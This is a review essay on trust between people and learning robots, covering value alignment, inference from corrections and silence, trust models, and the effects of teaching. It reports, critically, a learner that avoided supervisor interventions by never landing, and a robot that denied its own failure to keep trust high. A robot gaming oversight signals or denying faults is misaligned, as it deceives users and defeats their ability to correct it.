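# Trust between people and learning robots, and how it affects value alignment

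## What it means to trust a robot that is still learning

Researchers in human–robot interaction study trust between people and robots that change their behaviour in response to what people show them, tell them or stop them from doing. People decide how closely to watch such a robot and how much to leave to it. A household example in *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) illustrates most of the basic ideas. A user is teaching a robot arm to put away the dishes. The user wants the arm to stack the plates and to carry each one close to the table, so that a plate that slips does not break. The arm does not know either preference at first and has to infer both from the user's behaviour, which depends partly on what the user expects of the arm.

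### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the kitchen, because the user cannot be sure where the robot will put the plate, and the plate belongs to the user.

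Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the arm to finish or walking out of the room while it works. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because many other things affect reliance, including workload, self-confidence, time pressure and the effort of switching the machine on. A user who has to hold a crying child may let the arm carry on without trusting it much.

Whether people rely on a robot also depends on the stakes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had people clear a table with a robot. The table held water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and each time the robot reached for something, the person could let it proceed or step in. The team earned 2 points if the robot moved the can safely and lost 4 if it failed. It earned 3 points or lost 9 for the glass, and scored nothing if the person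 stepped in. Someone who puts the robot's chance of success at 70% should expect to gain 0.2 points by letting it move the can and to lose 0.6 by letting it move the glass. The same level of trust can therefore lead a person to rely on the robot for one object and intervene for the next, so anyone who infers trust from behaviour has to account for what was at risk.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Chen and colleagues saw undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, when inexperienced participants stopped the robot from moving the wine glass. They were afraid the glass would fall, although the robot could handle every object on the table. Lee and See's example of the opposite error, overtrust, is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for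 24 hours and ran aground.

A single overall level of trust can hide errors of both kinds. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how well trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and specificity, which is how well it follows the particular function and moment. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for robots. A user with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. A user with poor specificity sees it grasp reliably and assumes that it will also hand things over safely. The paper also distinguishes a person's trust from a machine's trustworthiness, and says designers should maximise trustworthiness. Raising trust is not an achievement by itself, because a plush exterior can do it without changing what the robot can do.

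### The user's values as a reward function

Value alignment, in this setting, means bringing the objective the robot pursues into line with what its user wants from the task. Researchers commonly write that objective as a reward function, a rule that scores each possible way of doing the job. For the dishes it can be as short as

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2

where f1 is the distance between the plate's final position and the stack, and f2 is the height at which the arm carries it. These are the features, and the robot can measure them. The reward weights w1 and w2 set how much each feature counts, and they stand for the user's values. Both are negative here, because more distance and more height are both worse. The robot has to learn them.

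To see what the weights do, suppose two users agree about what is good but differ about what matters more. The tidy user has weights of −0.8 on distance and −0.6 on height, and the cautious user has the reverse.

| Way of putting the plate away | f1 (distance) | f2 (height) | R, tidy user | R, cautious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried low, onto the stack | 0 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Carried high, onto the stack | 0 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.64 |
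| Carried low, left beside the stack | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.52 | −0.46 |

Both users like the first option best. If it is unavailable, for example because a tall jug stands in front of the stack, the tidy user wants the high carry and the cautious user prefers the plate left to one side. A robot with the wrong weights would look aligned until the jug appeared. The formula also cannot express a preference about anything that is not a feature. If the user minds the clatter of plates and noise is not a feature, the robot cannot capture that preference however much it adjusts the weights.

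Trust in the arm can therefore fail because its grip is poor or because its weights are wrong. Chen and colleagues could ignore the weights because their robot and its partner worked for the same known score, and they assumed that trust would depend mainly on how able the robot seemed. That assumption doesn't hold in value learning, where it is uncertain whether the person and the robot share an objective, and an arm with a flawless grip can still carry every plate at the wrong height.

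### What the user's behaviour reveals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of input, such as a push on the robot's arm or a nod, as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has spelled out that set. In their model, the probability that a user picks an option is proportional to exp(β·R), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward weights from the user's choice. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and raises the probability of those under which the choice was likely. This method is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

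A query is the simplest case because the robot chooses the options. Suppose the arm shows the user the high carry onto the stack and the low carry to one side, and asks which is better. With β at 10, the tidy user picks the high carry about 60% of the time and the cautious user about 14%. If the robot began with even odds between the two sets of weights, the answer "the high one" raises the probability it gives the tidy weights to 81%. Asking about the high and low carries onto the stack would have been almost useless for telling the two users apart, since both strongly prefer the low one.

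In a demonstration, the user guides the robot's arm through the task by hand. The user could have chosen any path, so the chosen one is evidence against all the others. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, where one demonstrated path rules out more reward functions than one comparison between two paths. But a demonstration may not show how the user weighs trade-offs. Our two users would both guide the plate low and onto the stack, and the robot would learn almost nothing about what to do when the jug is in the way.

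A user makes a correction while the robot is acting, for example by pushing its arm down as it carries a plate. The robot has to translate that push into a preference between whole paths, for instance by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly through the new point. It can learn about the user's preferences for height from the push, but not about stacking if the plate was going to reach the stack either way.

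In the remaining case, the user watches the plate go by and says nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat not pressing the off switch as a choice too, one that shows the user preferred the robot's current path to having it freeze where it was. The path only has to be better than freezing, so a user who would like plates carried at 0.2 may well sit through one carried at 0.8, since stopping the arm would leave the plate in midair.

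*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how badly a robot can go wrong when it treats silence as approval. In the paper's simulation, a supervisor stops a landing craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A learning method that aimed only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, so it drew no interventions but never landed. In their analysis, the problem depends on when the supervisor steps in. Avoiding interventions is enough to determine the right behaviour if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action and the best action is always unique. But if the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular disaster, a great many behaviours avoid intervention, and most of them are poor.

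Trust helps determine how closely a user supervises the robot. A wary user stays beside the arm and reacts to small faults, while a confident user in the next room reacts only on hearing something break.

### The two-way loop

In their 2025 position paper *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues define their field partly by mutual influence. The person acts in ways that influence the robot's behaviour, and the robot acts in ways that influence the person's input. They criticise current algorithms for often treating the teacher as a fixed and reliable source of information, when real teachers change their methods and get tired and frustrated.

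Some of this influence works through trust. The arm's behaviour changes the user's trust, which changes how much the user watches, corrects and answers. That input changes the arm's estimate of the weights, which changes its behaviour again. Lee and See had described part of this loop for machines that do not learn. People who distrust a system leave it switched off, so they see little of what it can do and have no occasion to trust it more. They check a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Small initial differences can then lead one person to hand everything to the machine and another to do everything by hand.

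Too little trust and too much trust both do more harm when the robot is still learning. A dish arm that stands idle gets no corrections, so it stays as bad as the user thinks it is. If the user lets it work unwatched, it gets no corrections either, and if it treats their silence as approval, it grows more certain of its current weights, whether or not they are right.

More trust does not always mean fewer and later corrections. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected it to, but found the reverse in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a robot arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script. For half of them the arm was on course to succeed in 75% of trials, and for the other half in 25%. When the arm took short, efficient paths, people first corrected the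 competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. When its movements revealed the goal early, the averages were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a good record raises expectations, so people correct a capable robot at the first sign of a slip but give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Each condition had only ten people, and the analysis treated every trial as independent, which overstates its certainty if each person consistently corrects early or late. The result also does not show that trust produced the effect. It does show that a robot's past performance can change when people correct it, and that specialists guessed the direction of the change wrong.

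### When the user's picture goes out of date

The ability of fixed automation stays the same apart from faults and repairs, so the user learns more about it with each day of use. Baraka and colleagues suggest that people treat robots less as tools of this sort and more as apprentices, which refine old skills and acquire new ones on the job. The user then has to judge an ability that keeps changing.

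Pagliarani and colleagues describe two ways a user's trust can fail to match a robot's ability. The robot's learned behaviour may improve while the user still judges it by the first sessions, or its hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes the user more confident. Suppose a robot arm spends its first week leaving plates beside the stack, and the user gives up and takes over. An update then fixes the fault, but the user has no way of noticing, because a robot's physical actions can be observed only while it performs them. Now suppose instead that the arm worked well from the start, but its gripper pads are slowly losing their hold. The user has stopped watching after seeing it handle a hundred plates safely.

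Underestimating a robot wastes what it can do, but overestimating one that shares a room with people can lead to an unexpected collision. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the user who comes to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers the most important case, and they point out that single-session studies cannot detect it. Because the field has mostly measured people's judgments with a single questionnaire after a brief encounter, it has the least evidence about the most dangerous kind of error.

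An up-to-date picture of the arm's learning would contain the features of the path it would now choose and the spread around each, which is how Habibian and colleagues summarise it. In their example, the expected stacking distance is 0 with no spread, and the expected height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Calibrated trust in that arm means leaving the stacking to it and watching the height. But the user never sees these figures and has to guess them from the arm's movements, and even from the questions it asks.

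People can guess what the arm has learned more easily when it responds at once. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people who see the behaviour change after each correction can tell how the robot interpreted it, whereas a robot that updates in batches leaves them unsure which correction caused the change. Automated cars, for example, learn only later from drivers overruling them on the road, according to Baraka and colleagues. A driver who brakes for a cyclist therefore gets no sign of whether the car will behave differently next time.

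Anyone who has to align a learning robot with its user, or judge whether someone else has done so, faces these problems in a rough order. They first have to measure the user's trust and predict how it will change, because they need both to interpret what the user does next. Then the user teaches the robot, and the robot asks questions. Someone has to interpret the resulting demonstrations, answers, corrections and silences, taking into account that the user's trust was changing throughout. The robot then adopts the values it has inferred, which changes the user's trust again. Only after that can anyone decide when to let the robot act alone.

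## Measuring trust and predicting how it changes

Researchers cannot observe trust directly. To measure how much an owner trusts a robot arm that handles dishes, they have to ask the owner, watch what the owner does, or record signals from the owner's body. All of these methods also pick up things other than trust, and the resulting errors carry over into any formula fitted to the measurements.

### Asking people

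Researchers most commonly measure trust with questionnaires. For automation in general, they often use a checklist by Jian and colleagues or a set of items by Muir and Moray. Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale specifically for robots. In its 14-item version, people judge how much of the time a robot will be reliable, predictable, friendly and so on. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) gave the scale repeatedly to 30 people while a four-legged robot fetched foam bricks for them or went to count the bricks in a store.

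Their results show how a single score can hide differences between kinds of trust. After the robot failed to deliver a brick and then apologised, average trust returned to 65.6 out of 100, almost exactly the 65.3 that people had given before meeting the robot. But scores on the warmth items, such as friendliness, had climbed to the high 70s, while scores on the competence items had recovered only to the low 60s. The competence items matter more to someone deciding whether to stop watching the robot.

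Different questionnaires can also give different results. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people play a soldier searching 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. The researchers sorted the participants into three groups by how their trust ratings had moved during the search, then compared the groups' answers to two questionnaires from the end of the session. Muir and Moray's questionnaire distinguished all three groups, but Lyons and Guznov's did not distinguish two of them from each other.

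A questionnaire at the end of a session doesn't show how trust changed during it. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) point out that two people can have the same level of trust at some moment while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it. To track these changes, researchers usually ask people to rate their trust on a slider after every trial, which is how Bhat and colleagues collected 100 ratings from each person. But each request interrupts the task and prompts people to judge the robot when they might otherwise have kept working.

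A less intrusive version lets people move the slider whenever they like. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) tested this with 65 people who directed a remote robot arm to pick up and place cargo in a simulated space station. When they moved the slider depended mostly on how far the task had progressed, and little on their level of trust or the robot's performance. An unchanged rating is therefore poor evidence that a person's trust has stayed the same.

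### Watching what people do

Researchers can measure trust through behaviour without interrupting people to question them. The simplest behaviour to record is whether a person hands a task to the robot. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people deliver medicine in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, the person either sent a robot on its own or drove it by remote control. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the choices of 16 people. The model assumes that trust is either high or low at any moment, can switch after each trial, and is visible only through its effects.

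In the fitted model, people with high trust sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones. People with low trust sent it on 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones. Delegation is therefore weak evidence of trust. If a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a person's trust is high, seeing that person send the robot on a simple delivery raises it only to 66%. Taking the controls is much more informative, because in this model people with high trust never do so on a simple delivery.

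Frequent delegation doesn't show that trust is well calibrated. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by remote control earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, and it would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match remote control. People with high trust, according to the model, nearly always sent the robot, although someone with an accurate view of it would never have done so, leaving aside the effort of driving by remote control.

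Agreement with a robot's advice is an ambiguous sign of trust because a person may agree for other reasons. A player who already wanted to send an armoured vehicle into a house will follow the drone's advice to do so even without trusting the drone. Interventions are also ambiguous, since Wang and colleagues found that people can be quicker to correct a competent robot arm than a clumsy one.

People's stated willingness to use a robot again can also differ from their trust ratings. After each task, Naderi and colleagues asked whether people would give the robot another chance at a similar job. The share who said yes fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two, while average trust fell from 65.2 to 61.0. Reliance therefore seems unlikely to change by a fixed amount for each point of trust.

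Some researchers estimate trust by combining several behavioural signs. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a beaker to a person and pour its contents into another beaker the person was holding. They told the 14 participants that the chemicals were hazardous, but the beaker held coarse salt. The arm varied its speed, how close it came and how high it poured. After each new movement, participants chose whether that movement or their favourite so far increased their trust more. Motion sensors recorded where the person's head was pointing, how quickly they reacted, how far they moved and how well their hand kept pace with the arm. The best classifier used these signs and the smoothness of the robot's path to predict the participants' choices correctly 84% of the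 time.

These choices are preferences between two movements, and a person can prefer one movement while trusting neither. The 84% also depends on artificial data. The researchers added 630 artificial comparisons to the 210 real ones from the experiment, giving each the label that most of its five nearest real neighbours had. They describe splitting the data into training and test sets only after this step. If the test set included artificial comparisons, part of the 84% measures how well the classifier reproduced the researchers' labelling rule.

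The differences between participants may be the more useful finding. A preference for the new movement was associated with more attention to the task in one participant and less in another. If a robot had taken watchfulness as a sign of distrust, it would have judged only the second of these two correctly.

### Signals from the body

Bodily signals would let a machine estimate a person's trust continuously without asking them anything. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this purpose. In a simulator, 31 people sat through two fully automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes each, during which a pedestrian crossed the road, a truck overtook unexpectedly and heavy rain fell. Each person rated their trust from 1 to 10 at 17 points and used a lever throughout to report discomfort. Sensors recorded their heart rate and gaze direction, and software scored their faces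 for six emotions and a neutral expression.

The best classifier used ten seconds of these signals to pick the right one of ten trust levels 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well it would estimate a new driver's trust. Bhalla and colleagues had only 17 real ratings per person and filled in the levels between them by linear interpolation. They then cut the recordings into windows that began a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 99% of their time span and usually had almost the same label. A classifier can score well on such data by matching a window to a near copy in its training data. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data held back from training, but they report no test on people whose data were left out of training entirely.

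Their results for discomfort add to this doubt. People had reported discomfort continuously, so no values had to be filled in, and the same signals explained at most 17% of its variation. Yet discomfort and trust were strongly correlated, at −0.73 in the first drive and −0.97 in the second.

The emotion scores contributed most to the trust classifier, which is surprising given *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, by van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025). Their participants sat in a moving simulator while the car cornered briskly and braked for a pedestrian, and turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt. They reported the most discomfort in this condition. Software could analyse 24 of the 32 faces, and 15 of those stayed neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, possibly from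 relief. Fear was the rarest expression. The researchers checked the results against the video and found that the software had not missed any visible reactions.

Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, did better. Predictions from a model that used it alone correlated significantly with the comfort ratings of 11 of the 14 people left out of its training. Predictions from a model that used only the car's acceleration did so for all 14. The comparison favours acceleration because the car repeated the same recorded motion for each driving style, so the model could learn when discomfort usually came. Skin conductance also rises with workload and motion sickness, so a high reading does not show what caused it.

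These were measurements of comfort and perceived risk, which can change differently from trust. Some of van Elburg and colleagues' participants said they trusted the car more after seeing it brake in good time for the pedestrian. Counting every moment of tension detected by a sensor as a loss of trust would have given the wrong result for these participants. Researchers who estimate drivers' trust on the road face the same difficulty.

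### Predicting trust from the robot's record

The owner of a dish arm won't rate it after every plate, so a robot that needs to know the owner's trust has to predict it between ratings. Guo and Yang do this from the robot's record of successes and failures. Their trust dynamics model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. One of them, α, stands for good experience with the robot, and the other, β, for bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

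trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds v_s to α, and each failure adds v_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expects before seeing the robot work. Suppose the owner of the arm starts with α = 6 and β = 4, with v_s = 1 and v_f = 3.

| What has happened | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Then one failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
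| Then nine successes | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |

Trust changes gradually because each new experience is added to a running total. One failure undoes almost all the trust gained from five successes, and the arm then needs nine more successes to bring trust back to its earlier peak. Guo and Yang chose this form because earlier experiments had found that present trust depends on previous trust, that failures usually affect it more than successes do, and that it stabilizes as people gain experience.

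The running total also accounts for the settling down. Suppose that the owner has used the arm for months and has reached α = 110 and β = 40, which again gives a trust of 0.73. One more failure now lowers it only to 0.72. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, predicted trust approaches

r·v_s / (r·v_s + (1 − r)·v_f)

With these numbers, that comes to 0.75 for an arm that succeeds 90% of the time. If the owner's trust is the chance of success they expect, the model predicts that they will keep undertrusting the arm however long they use it, because they weigh each failure three times as heavily as a success.

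A success can move trust more than a failure does, even when v_f is larger, because someone who already expects the arm to fail learns little from another failure. With α = 2 and β = 8, a success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.27 and a failure lowers it to 0.15.

The four numbers differ from person to person. The robot starts with values typical of earlier users, adjusts them during a short training session in which the new user rates their trust in it after every task, and adjusts them again after each later rating. Guo and Yang tested this on data from 39 people who had each rated their trust in four simulated surveillance drones over 100 trials. They predicted each person's ratings partly from the other 38 people's data. After ten training trials, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.059 with a rating every second trial, 0.072 with one every ten trials, and 0.085 with one every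 25.

Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139 on the same data. The second was OPTIMo (Xu and Dudek, 2015), which treats trust as a hidden variable and infers it from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, including interventions. Guo and Yang removed the behavioural part so that all three models would use the same inputs, which put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. The full version can update its estimate when a person starts to intervene more, even if the robot's record is unchanged, whereas the Beta model can't do so until the next rating.

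Gaussian-process models treat trust as a smooth function of the task rather than a single overall level. If an owner watches a robot arm carry plates safely, predicted trust rises a lot for carrying bowls and less for carrying sharp knives. This is closer to what Lee and See meant by specificity, but someone has to specify how similar the tasks are.

All these models require a definition of success. Guo and Yang's drones either identified a threat correctly or did not. Bhat and colleagues had a harder case because their soldier wanted both to stay healthy and to finish quickly. They counted the drone's advice as a success when following it earned more reward than ignoring it would have, with fixed weights for health and time. Their prediction error was 0.127. A robot that is still learning its user's values does not yet have those weights. If it carries a plate high onto the stack, it cannot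 be sure whether the owner counts that as a success or a failure, so it cannot be sure whether trust has risen or fallen.

### When the robot improves

Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant, and list robots that learn among the cases that still need testing. The dish arm example shows how the model's prediction can go wrong for such robots. If the arm fails ten times while it is learning and then succeeds twenty times in a row, α ends at 26 and β at 34, so predicted trust is 0.43. The arm would need another 25 successes to return to its starting value of 0.60.

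The model adds up all experience without discounting any of it, so the order of events makes no difference. An arm that succeeds twenty times and then fails ten times, perhaps because its gripper pads have worn out, also ends at 0.43. The model predicts the same trust in a robot that has just mastered the task as in one that has just lost the ability to do it. The prediction is also confident, because the standard deviation of the distribution has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.06.

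This is an error only if people discount old experience. If owners really hold ten early failures against an arm for that long, the model is right, and they undertrust a robot that has learned its job. There is little evidence on which is true. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) found that a model that accounted for the order of events performed better for people who had worked with agents of varying capability in quick succession. It suggests as a possible explanation that recent experience may weigh more heavily than older experience, but the study did not establish this.

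An obvious fix is to shrink α and β a little before each update. If the model multiplies both by 0.9, predicted trust ends at 0.78 for the arm that improves and 0.14 for the arm that wears out. But the model then loses some of the stability that Guo and Yang wanted, because a model that discounts old evidence quickly enough to follow a learner will overreact to a single failure by a robot with a long good record. After a very long run of successes, one failure would cut predicted trust from nearly 1 to 0.75, whether the run had lasted for a hundred plates or a thousand.

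Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) include a discount factor of this kind in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*. They mainly wanted to update trust during a task instead of only at the end. A person first guided a robot arm through carrying a tile past an obstacle, and the researchers used these demonstrations to learn a reward function. The model then scored each of the 20 steps in the robot's own attempts and adjusted predicted trust after every step. Over five test runs, the ordinary Beta model was closer to the person's rating in the first two, and the new model was closer in the last three. In the fifth run, the new model's error was 0.2 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for the ordinary model.

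This does not settle whether the new model can track trust in a robot that is still learning. All the data came from one person, a 25-year-old man with experience of working with robots, and the robot's behaviour was fixed before he began to rate it. The printed discounting formula also conflicts with the text, which describes older experience as fading. The formula keeps the latest value of α in full and adds discounted copies of the earlier ones, which, taken literally, makes old evidence count for more as time passes. The program may well do what the text describes, but Dagdanov and colleagues report that their model grows more confident with every step, as one would expect if it keeps accumulating evidence.

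The hidden Markov model that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted to their hospital data solves the problem in another way. It keeps no record of past deliveries beyond the current state of trust. Each successful delivery gives a person with low trust a 21% chance of switching to high trust, so after twenty successes in a row the probability of high trust is 99%, however many failures came before them. The model may discard too much history, since it treats someone who has seen five hundred successes as exactly as likely to lose trust after the next failure as someone who has seen five. The researchers also fitted it to data from robots whose success rate never changed.

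Even with discounting, these models would mispredict how people react to repeated errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that assists with bathing fell when it first made errors, then rose almost to their original level even though the errors continued. A Beta model cannot reproduce this if the mix of successes and failures stays the same, because a mix that lowered trust in one stage would lower it further, or hold it steady, in the next. For trust to recover, each failure would have to matter less than the one before, so v_f would have to fall as people got used to the errors.

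Trust also depends on whether a robot's failures repeat or vary. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. The arm froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip a piece. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less among people who saw the same failure three times than among those who saw three different ones. A formula that adds the same v_f for every failure would give the same result for both groups. The finding is mildly encouraging for robots that learn, since an arm that has not yet been taught how to stack plates will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, and its owner can learn to expect it. But the arm in this experiment was not learning, and the participants could do nothing to stop the failures.

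### Differences between people

Fitting the four numbers separately for each person accounts for some people being more forgiving than others, but not for people whose trust follows a different pattern altogether. Bhat and colleagues grouped their participants by the Beta model's prediction error and by their average trust rating. They called the largest group "Bayesian decision makers". Their trust was generally high and changed much as the model predicted. "Disbelievers" were also predictable, but their trust stayed low. "Oscillators" changed their ratings too rapidly for the model to predict them well. Guo and Yang had found the same three patterns in their own data.

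The third group is, more or less by definition, the people the model fails to fit. Their ratings may have jumped about because their trust did, because they used the slider carelessly, or because they were reacting to something other than the drone's success. They reported more frustration than the Bayesian decision makers, which suggests that something about the task bothered them.

Bhat and colleagues also looked for traits that would predict a person's group before the work began. Disbelievers expected less of automation than either of the other groups, and they were less extroverted than the oscillators. The groups differed more weakly in agreeableness. The researchers tested eight traits in 45 people, and only the difference in expectations would remain statistically significant, narrowly, after correcting for that many tests. That result is also the least surprising, since people who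 expect little of machines might well give one low ratings throughout.

Disbelievers are a particular problem for a robot that learns. Low trust that responds to failures can recover as the robot improves, but disbelievers' ratings stayed low through 100 houses. A robot that waited for their trust to rise before taking on more of the work might wait indefinitely.

### Trust after a mistake

A robot can also try to win back trust by apologising after an error. Naderi and colleagues had their robot show a sad face, apologise and ask for a second chance. When it failed to deliver a brick, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. When it failed at counting bricks, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. Every participant received the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned without one.

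Mangalindan and colleagues compared four ways for a robot to respond after a failed delivery: a short explanation, a long explanation that included what staff were doing about the fault, an apology with a promise that it would not happen again, and a denial that it had made a mistake. Their model gives the probability that a person's trust is high afterwards.

| Robot's response to a failure | If trust was high before | If trust was low before |
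|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring low trust. These differences are based on few failures. The study had 16 people with 60 trials each, so even if they had sent the robot every time, they would have seen about 240 failures, or about 60 for each response, and the model divides those again by level of trust. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, because it would protect trust by deceiving the user.

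Admitting a fault may help even when the robot cannot say what went wrong. In the puzzle experiment, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three versions of a robot. One carried on after a failure as if nothing had happened. Another said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes. The third named the fault and corrected it where it could. People rated both versions that acknowledged failures above the one that did not, especially when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one.

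Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that failed again lost more trust if it had promised to improve than if it had said nothing. A robot that is still learning is likely to break such a promise, since it will probably repeat the mistake several times before it has had enough corrections.

None of these responses improves the robot's performance, so they help the user only if the user had lost too much trust. In the hospital task, sending the robot earned 17.5 points less on average than driving it by remote control, so an explanation that persuaded someone to send it again would have lowered their score.

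## What teaching a robot does to the teacher's trust

Three experiments have compared people who taught a machine with people who did not. Teaching raised trust in one, lowered it in another and made no measurable difference in the third. How well the machine performs after the lessons has affected trust more consistently. Teachers might still be expected to trust a robot more than people who merely use it because teaching, unlike an apology, can make the robot more capable. Someone who has guided a dish-handling robot arm through its task has also watched it learn, and may feel that its successes are partly their own.

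### Teachers compared with onlookers

The best evidence that teaching builds trust comes from Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. They randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to making almost none. The teachers lost less trust than the supervisors during the early mistakes, had more trust in how the robot would perform on additional tasks, and gave themselves more credit for its improvement. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

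In an earlier experiment with 220 people and 15 trials, the same researchers found that teachers' trust follows the robot's progress during training. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that trust in turn affects whether people instruct the robot or evaluate what it has done.

In the Beta model's terms, the teachers in the 2024 experiment behaved as if each failure counted for less. Suppose a teacher and a supervisor both start with α = 6 and β = 4, then watch a dish arm fail five times and then succeed ten times. Each success adds 1 to α for both, but each failure adds 3 to β for the supervisor and only 2 for the teacher. Predicted trust falls to 0.24 for the supervisor and 0.30 for the teacher after the failures, then rises to 0.46 and 0.53 after the successes. Chi and Malle did not fit this model, so the numbers only illustrate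 the pattern.

The robot may not have deserved the teachers' extra trust. The experimenters controlled its behaviour, so the teachers were taking credit for progress they had at most partly caused. Trusting the robot with additional tasks also makes sense only if what it has learned carries over to those tasks.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite effect with software that appeared to detect faces in photographs. The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes around the faces by hand, errors included. Each of the 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images. About half corrected the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. The others only marked each image as right or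 wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In both groups, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who gave feedback trusted the system less (η² = 0.049) and thought it less accurate (η² = 0.035) than people who did not. The statistic η² is the share of the variation in answers associated with the difference between groups, so feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Average trust differed by a little under half a standard deviation. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected feedback to raise trust when the system improved and to lower it otherwise, but they found no sign that the effect depended on improvement. With only about 25 people in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference of that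 kind.

In the experiment, correcting errors made people more pessimistic about the system's accuracy. This lower trust isn't necessarily worse, because the result doesn't show that their estimates moved further from the truth.

*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) used a real robot, the small humanoid NAO, and found no effect of teaching on trust. Of 143 adults, 35 taught the robot to tell circles, squares and triangles apart by marking its choices as right or wrong. Another 33 watched an experimenter teach it, 38 were told only that it had been trained, and 37 were told nothing about the training. The robot needed about 15 rounds of feedback to learn the shapes. Participants then rated the robot and played a card game in which it suggested answers.

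Teaching made people feel they had invested more of themselves in the robot. Teachers averaged 3.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.57 among people who had heard nothing about the training, and differences between groups accounted for 21% of the variation. Group differences accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in trust in the robot's ability, emotional trust and confidence in its answers, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The people who had heard nothing about the training gave the highest average ratings on all three.

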